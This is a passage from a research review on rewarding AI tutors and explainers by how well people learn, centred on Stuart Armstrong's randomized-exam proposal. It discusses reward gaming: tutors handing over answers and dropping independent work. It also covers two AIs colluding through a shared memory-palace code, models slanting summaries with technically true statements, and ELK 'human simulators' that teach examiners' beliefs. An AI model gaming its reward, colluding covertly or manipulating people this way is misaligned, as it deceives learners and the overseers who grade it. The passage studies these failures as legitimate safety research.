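Training also cut the use of one useful technique, setting problems for the student to try independently, to 0%. Good tutors reduce their help as a student improves, but each training dialogue covered a single problem and ended with an immediate test.

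The tutor dropped independent work, much as schools drop topics that an exam rarely covers. Letting a student struggle alone with one problem could reduce the help they need with the next five, but the software calculated the reward before that benefit would appear. The student might also get stuck and write less that is useful for the test, which would lower the reward.

Longer training dialogues with several problems could give independent work time to improve the student's results. The simulated student would also have to change realistically from one problem to the next. Llama-3.1-8B starts every dialogue with the same abilities, so it can't become more independent over a term.

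For human students, the lack of independent work could matter more than the gain in justification. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse when they had to work alone. A tutor that never sets independent work might also leave students unprepared to work alone, even if it never gives an answer away.

### Limits of the simulated results

The comparison of the four versions uses one training run for each, all with the smallest tutor. A different random seed could produce different handover rates. The 95% intervals don't include this uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of test problems. The difference between 31% and 61% is large, but it would be more convincing if it appeared in several runs.

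All the training used one student model, so the tutors may have adapted to its particular weaknesses. Tests with other students are somewhat reassuring. In simulated dialogues with a different student, a language model judge scored the 27B tutor's support for the student's own reasoning at 0.96 out of 1, up from 0.60 before training. But when the researchers told every tutor the scoring criteria, the untrained version reached 0.90. These scores measure the quality of the tutoring and don't show whether anyone learned more.

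The simulated student was also unusually cooperative, with instructions that it would do best to collaborate with the teacher. Adak and colleagues distinguish tutors that leak answers through ordinary helpfulness from those that leak them when a learner pushes. Eduardo's training mostly addressed the first kind of leak. Real pupils often push for answers, as they did in the Turkish chat logs, and a tutor that holds back with a polite student may give in to an impatient one.

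A tutor that rarely gives away solutions can also teach poorly. In the TutorRL study, a version of Google's LearnLM gave away the solution in only 0.9% of dialogues, but the student's success rate rose by just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may hold back too much when students need direct help. Some learners might do better after seeing a full solution and then trying a variant alone, but that would count as a failure under Eduardo's reward.

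### Trials with people

No published trial appears to have measured what people learn from a tutor whose messages were trained on a student's test score. Only 15 of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed trained or optimised a tutor.

In a study by He and colleagues, 200 medical students tried several AI tutors, including TutorRL and ClinTutor-R1. On average, they rated TutorRL 6.55 out of 10 and ClinTutor-R1 8.61. But TutorRL had been trained in mathematics, and the researchers did not test what the students had learned from either tutor.

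Three human studies address parts of the question. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an advantage with simulated students carries over to real ones. They trained a system to choose among 20 sets of teaching instructions for a chatbot, using a language model's rating of each conversation as the reward. With simulated students, the system averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the chatbot's usual instructions. With 359 Dutch secondary-school pupils, it averaged 0.565, compared with 0.569 for the usual instructions.

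The live system had much less simulated training than the one that did well in simulation, and it kept learning from pupils during the trial, so the result doesn't show that simulated training fails in general. But it is a good reason not to assume that Eduardo's gains will carry over.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did measure learning. Pupils at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course with the same chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a fixed sequence of practice problems or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem. The algorithm used each pupil's code and conversations with the chatbot to estimate what they knew.

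Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. This is encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning can help people learn over months. But the algorithm chose the exercises, not the tutor's words, so it could not succeed through handover.

*StudentBench* (2026) shows that researchers can compare many tutors by what people learn from them. Its 2,383 participants worked with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor to prepare for sections of the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. Average gains with AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent.

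A similar trial could compare a tutor trained with the full Eduardo recipe to one trained without the pass-or-fail conditions. Their transfer gains with the simulated student differed by only 0.02. If copying a solution teaches people less than working it out, learners taught by the full-recipe tutor should do better on a later test without AI. The trial would need about 400 learners per group to detect an effect as large as the loss in the Turkish school.

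## An exam drawn from a pool too large to memorise: Armstrong's proposal

The Eduardo researchers tested a simulated student on one new problem. In February 2017, years before anyone trained such a tutor, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar reward for an AI that explains things to people, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *True understanding comes from passing exams*. The AI would earn the reward when the person it had taught correctly answered one question, which a computer would pick at random from an enormous pool. Armstrong did not run an experiment.

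Armstrong thinks that getting the truth out of an AI is fairly easy in principle, because people can ask it to report a formally defined property of its model of the world. But a true report can be misleading or incomprehensible. An AI could truthfully say that a plan would reduce cancer without mentioning that everyone would be dead. Or it could report a ratio between obscure proteins that even an expert couldn't interpret. In either case, the listener would probably do badly on questions about the AI's other predictions.

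### How the exam works

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a bypass, and an AI can forecast traffic on every street. Armstrong's design needs two AIs, an explainer and a second AI that puts the exam question into plain words. Armstrong compares the second to an exam invigilator.

1. Both AIs start with the same forecast.
2. Software builds a pool of yes/no questions about the town after the bypass opens, such as whether more than 400 cars will use Mill Lane between 8 and 9 a.m. on a certain day. It keeps questions that the shared forecast puts close to 50–50, and adds the opposite of each.
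3. The explainer receives new evidence, such as a traffic survey, updates its forecast and talks to a councillor.
4. Software picks one question at random, and the invigilator words it for the councillor.
5. The councillor answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

Each part of the design blocks a way to cheat:

| Part of the design | What the AIs could do without it |
|---|---|
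| The explainer doesn't know which question will come up | Tell the councillor the answer |
| The pool is enormous | Teach a list of answers |
| The invigilator hasn't seen the new evidence | Hint at the answer in the wording |
| The invigilator never talks to the councillor | Find out what the explainer said, work out the answer and pass it on |
| The odds start near 50–50 | Rely on answers that were already obvious before the survey |
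| Every question has its opposite in the pool | Tell the councillor always to say "no" |
| The exam is a surprise | Teach properly only before an exam |

The ban on conversation matters because the councillor could otherwise carry information between the AIs without understanding it. Armstrong discusses this problem in an earlier version of the idea, *Humans as a truth channel*.

Adding the opposites ensures that exactly half of the right answers are "yes". Near-even odds alone would not ensure this. If the survey shows that traffic will be lighter than expected everywhere, the answer to nearly every "more than" question becomes "no".

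Holding the exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong made it an occasional surprise. The earlier post suggests about one conversation in a thousand. A single yes/no answer is weak evidence, because someone who guesses is right half the time. If the explainer's learners answer 60% of questions correctly, it takes about 200 exams, and so about 200,000 conversations, to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. A popular chatbot could reach that number, but the exam could not show whether one explanation to a dozen councillors had worked.

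### The arithmetic of rote teaching

Suppose an explainer has a learner memorise the answers to m questions from a pool of N, and the learner guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. If the computer picks one question at random, then:

expected score = m/N + (1 − m/N) × c

The table gives the expected score of a learner who has memorised 20 answers:

| Questions in the pool | Four options (c = 0.25) | Yes or no (c = 0.5) |
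|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The Force Concept Inventory has 30 questions, and its answers have leaked. On a four-option test of that length, a student who memorises 20 answers and guesses the rest would score 0.75 on average, more than the 0.70 of a student who understands 60% of the subject and guesses the rest. If the questions came from a pool of 3,000, the first student's average would fall to 0.26, while the second's would stay at 0.70.

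The bypass pool could be far larger. Asking about each of 500 streets for every hour of a year would give nearly 4.4 million questions, before adding the opposites. An explainer can't get a person to memorise a useful share of those answers. But the formula assumes that each memorised item answers only one question.

### When one rule answers many questions

A program that generates thousands of questions has to follow a rule, and a learner may be able to exploit that rule. In the refrigerator example, the program could write 3,000 questions by placing the evaporating pipes in one location and the condensing pipes in another, then asking which location gets warmer. A learner could answer all 3,000 by memorising "the place with the condensing pipes", without knowing why that place gets warmer or where the energy from the plug goes.

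If each memorised rule answers k questions, and no two rules answer the same question, m/N in the formula becomes mk/N. Twenty rules that each answer 100 questions cover 2,000 questions in a pool of 3,000. The expected score on a four-option test is then 0.75, the same as for 20 memorised answers in a pool of 30. The number of different ideas in the pool therefore matters more than the number of questions.

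A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that the AI could compress a table of questions and answers, as a computer compresses a file, and teach that. Armstrong replied that a person would have to use the compressed table in their head, and that understanding helps people do this. This is a good reply if the questions are varied, because people remember a connected account more easily than thousands of separate facts, but it is much weaker if a few rules cover the pool. The Eduardo researchers changed each problem's numbers or story, but still needed a separate condition to discourage the tutor from giving away the method.

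Sometimes the rule is what the learner needs. "The bypass takes lorries off the streets north of the river" would help a councillor answer thousands of questions and decide how to vote. But a councillor can also do well on Armstrong's near-even questions with a summary that contains very little information. Because each threshold is close to the value that both AIs originally expected, the councillor mainly needs to know whether the survey moved the forecast up or down. If it raised the forecast for every street, "expect more traffic than we thought" is enough for almost full marks. Asking how much traffic will rise, or which streets will change most, would make this shortcut less useful.

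Another commenter suggested that the two AIs could use a memory palace, a technique for remembering information by picturing objects in an imaginary building. The explainer would have the councillor memorise a row of objects that encodes its forecast. The invigilator could then replace a question about traffic with "Is the third object a warm colour?" Armstrong accepted that this might work but called it "rather brittle", because both AIs would have to know the exact sequence. He suggested making them less certain about each other. He was also unsure whether memorised data would beat understanding when the pool held a billion questions.

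Developers could make shared codes harder to establish by pairing the explainer with invigilators it had never trained with. People could also check the invigilator's wording, at least for questions about traffic. But Armstrong designed the invigilator for questions that people can't understand in their original form, so they would struggle to check whether the plain version meant the same thing.

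It is unclear whether many suitable questions of that kind exist. A third commenter could not think of a large set of questions that a computer could generate, that people could not understand at first, and that an AI could make understandable. The only examples the commenter could think of were like asking whether the 2,356th parameter of a complicated system would exceed a certain value at a certain time. The bypass questions avoid this difficulty because people already understand them, but that also means there is little need to test people on them.

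### Questions that miss what matters

Suppose the bypass would delay ambulances at rush hour, and one question in 10,000 is about this. If the explainer never mentions ambulances, the councillor has to guess on those questions and gets half of them right instead of all. The omission lowers the expected score by only 0.005 percentage points. With one exam per thousand conversations, an ambulance question would come up about once in ten million conversations.

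A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that most of the changes in an AI's forecast might be unimportant to people. A person could understand the forecast broadly without knowing every detail, or answer many detailed questions but miss the change that mattered most. Armstrong replied that this was "indeed an issue, and I'm thinking about it".

One suggestion in the comments was to add a third AI that writes questions and earns a reward when the explainer can answer them but the person can't. It might discover that the councillor knows nothing about ambulances. But it would earn the same reward by asking about traffic in an obscure car park at 3 a.m., so it would not reliably find the important gaps in the person's knowledge.

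Another solution is to have people decide which topics matter and give those topics more weight when drawing questions. This would help with known concerns, but not if a council had never thought about ambulances. An explainer that knew the weights could also neglect every low-weight topic.

Four months after the exam post, Armstrong's *Understanding the important facts* (2017) proposed a different standard. An AI rewarded for improving people's general understanding might teach them about air pressure in Antarctica and neglect to tell them whether humans are still free. Armstrong therefore suggested that a person understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement that improved their understanding would radically change their opinion of it. For example, someone who approves of a future without knowing that "brain slugs" control everyone has missed an important fact.

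Armstrong noticed that a true statement can also cause unjustified alarm. In the example, the brain slugs turn out to be popular hats in which people store backup memories. The revised standard allows a statement to change someone's mind if further informative statements would change it back.

This addresses the ambulance problem better than a larger pool would, because it looks for facts that would affect the decision. Researchers could try a version with people, in which councillors vote on the bypass after receiving an explanation. A critic with access to the same evidence would then show them short true statements, and researchers would count how many changed their vote. If 40 out of 100 did so after learning about the ambulances, the explanation probably left out something important.

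But the new standard has two weaknesses. If Armstrong's exam defines understanding, a statement about ambulances improves understanding only if it helps people answer questions in the pool, so the standard wouldn't cover any topic the pool leaves out entirely. The standard also doesn't specify when to stop adding statements. A critic might reverse someone's vote with one true statement and restore it with another, so the final vote could depend on which came last.

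### Misleading people with true statements

An explainer can mislead people even if it mentions every important fact. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested this by giving language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, in 160 scenarios from areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one in the role of an organisation with a goal, such as persuading people to buy a financial product.

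When given a goal, the 12 model configurations still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts on average, compared with 99.6% in the neutral summaries. But they put favourable facts earlier. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. The models also worded the facts to suit the goal, such as by calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". On a scale from −1 to 1, this slant rose by 0.20 on average.

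Readers of either summary could score well on an exam about the six facts but still form different opinions of the product. The main scores describe the summaries, so they don't show how much readers' opinions or decisions would change. The models also had only six facts to fit in, while an explainer choosing from thousands has much more opportunity to leave something out.

Graders may not notice misleading statements either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. False statements appeared in 51% of the models' conversations, and misleading but technically true ones appeared in 37%. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category (kappa = 0.36).

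Armstrong did not regard the exam as a full solution. A year later, Armstrong critiqued another proposal for making AI safe in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writing that "it is easy to manipulate humans with strict truths" and that the problem of getting informative outputs was unresolved.

### Who writes the answer key?

In Armstrong's design, the questions are about the explainer's own forecast, so if the survey data are wrong, a councillor can get full marks by believing something false. An explainer that controlled its forecast could also simplify it, at the expense of accuracy, to make it easier to teach. Developers would therefore have to finalise the forecast before the explanation starts and reward its accuracy separately.

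They would also need to be able to read it. A traffic model has explicit outputs, but much of what a modern AI knows is in internal states that people can't easily interpret. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the resulting problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In their example, an AI predicts what cameras will show, and people choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. The AI may have information that someone will tamper with the cameras, but people have no reliable way to extract it.

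The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond on a pedestal. A "direct translator" reports whether the AI's model predicts that the diamond is there, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would believe. They give the same answer unless the camera is misleading. If human examiners write the answer key from what they see, an explainer that teaches the examiners' beliefs scores as well as one that teaches the truth.

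A mistake in the answer key makes this worse. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that if examiners mark even one false answer as correct, an AI that says what they believe will outscore one that always tells the truth. If the key contains no mistakes, the marks don't favour either strategy.

A chess experiment shows what can happen when a stronger AI writes the key. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, taught four grandmasters ideas that they had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. The grandmasters tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for them, and then tried new positions that used the same ideas. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

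| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 positions at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to a single position. The study had no control group, and the new positions may have been easier. Moves also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move but decided against it, and were marked wrong whatever their reasons. Still, AlphaZero's results against strong opponents are a good reason to trust its choices in general, and few other subjects have such a convenient check.

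For those subjects, examiners have three main alternatives to trusting the explainer's own answers.

**Later events.** If the town builds the bypass, traffic counters can settle the questions a year later, and neither the explainer nor the examiners need to know the answers in advance. But a year is a long time to wait for a reward, and the counters can't show what would have happened if the council had voted the other way. The answers are also only as reliable as the instruments that record the events, as the camera example shows.

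**Formal checks.** Software can check a long proof even if no examiner could have found it, so an exam could ask which statements follow from the proof. Where this method applies, the answer key is very reliable, but it covers only what someone has managed to define formally. In Armstrong's cancer example, people had defined "humans have cancer" but not "humans are still alive", so a correct formal answer left out what mattered most.

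Researchers can test an explainer on questions that they can answer but the learner can't. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes such experiments, in which experts stood in for advanced AI systems. One expert argued for the right answer to a tricky physics problem, another argued for a worse one, and a judge had up to ten minutes to decide between them. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Questions with known answers are the easiest to use, but an explainer that does well on them may not do well on questions that nobody can answer yet. An explainer could also pass by teaching what the examiners believe, even if they are wrong.

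Combining them is best. Developers could train an explainer on known answers, then test it on questions whose answers the examiners will only learn later, such as the results of unfinished experiments. An explainer that only repeats what the examiners believe should do worse when the results surprise them.

### Later work on rewarding understanding

No one appears to have built Armstrong's full design. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, suggest what can happen when models aren't rewarded for being understood. All nine recent models they studied used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and also used more phrases such as "this asymmetry bites", in which a lifeless thing performs a living thing's action. Earlier research has linked such features to difficulty in reading. Clark and colleagues suspect that training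 models to reach correct answers in as few words as possible is partly responsible, and found that a length penalty made one model's language less like people's. They did not test readers' comprehension.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models should track what a user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the model. This could make explanations more useful than fixed text, but the same information would also help an explainer find the easiest way to get a particular person to pass an exam.

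*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a reward based on people's responses. The researchers trained a simulator on about 21,000 human decisions and used its predictions to reward a model that writes explanations. The simulator was 71% accurate on unseen texts. As with the science news articles, explanations from a model trained this way need testing on people. The reward also depends on what people decide, not on whether they understand the reasons.

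*Self-CTRL* (2026) avoids the problem of the missing answer key by having a model explain its own behaviour. An explanation scores well if it helps a simulator predict what the model will do, and researchers can check the predictions by running the model. For example, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a useful explanation if it were accurate, even though the policy it describes is bad. The method is much like the prediction tests for loan systems, except that software takes the test. Researchers would have to give people the same test to find out whether they can use the explanations too.
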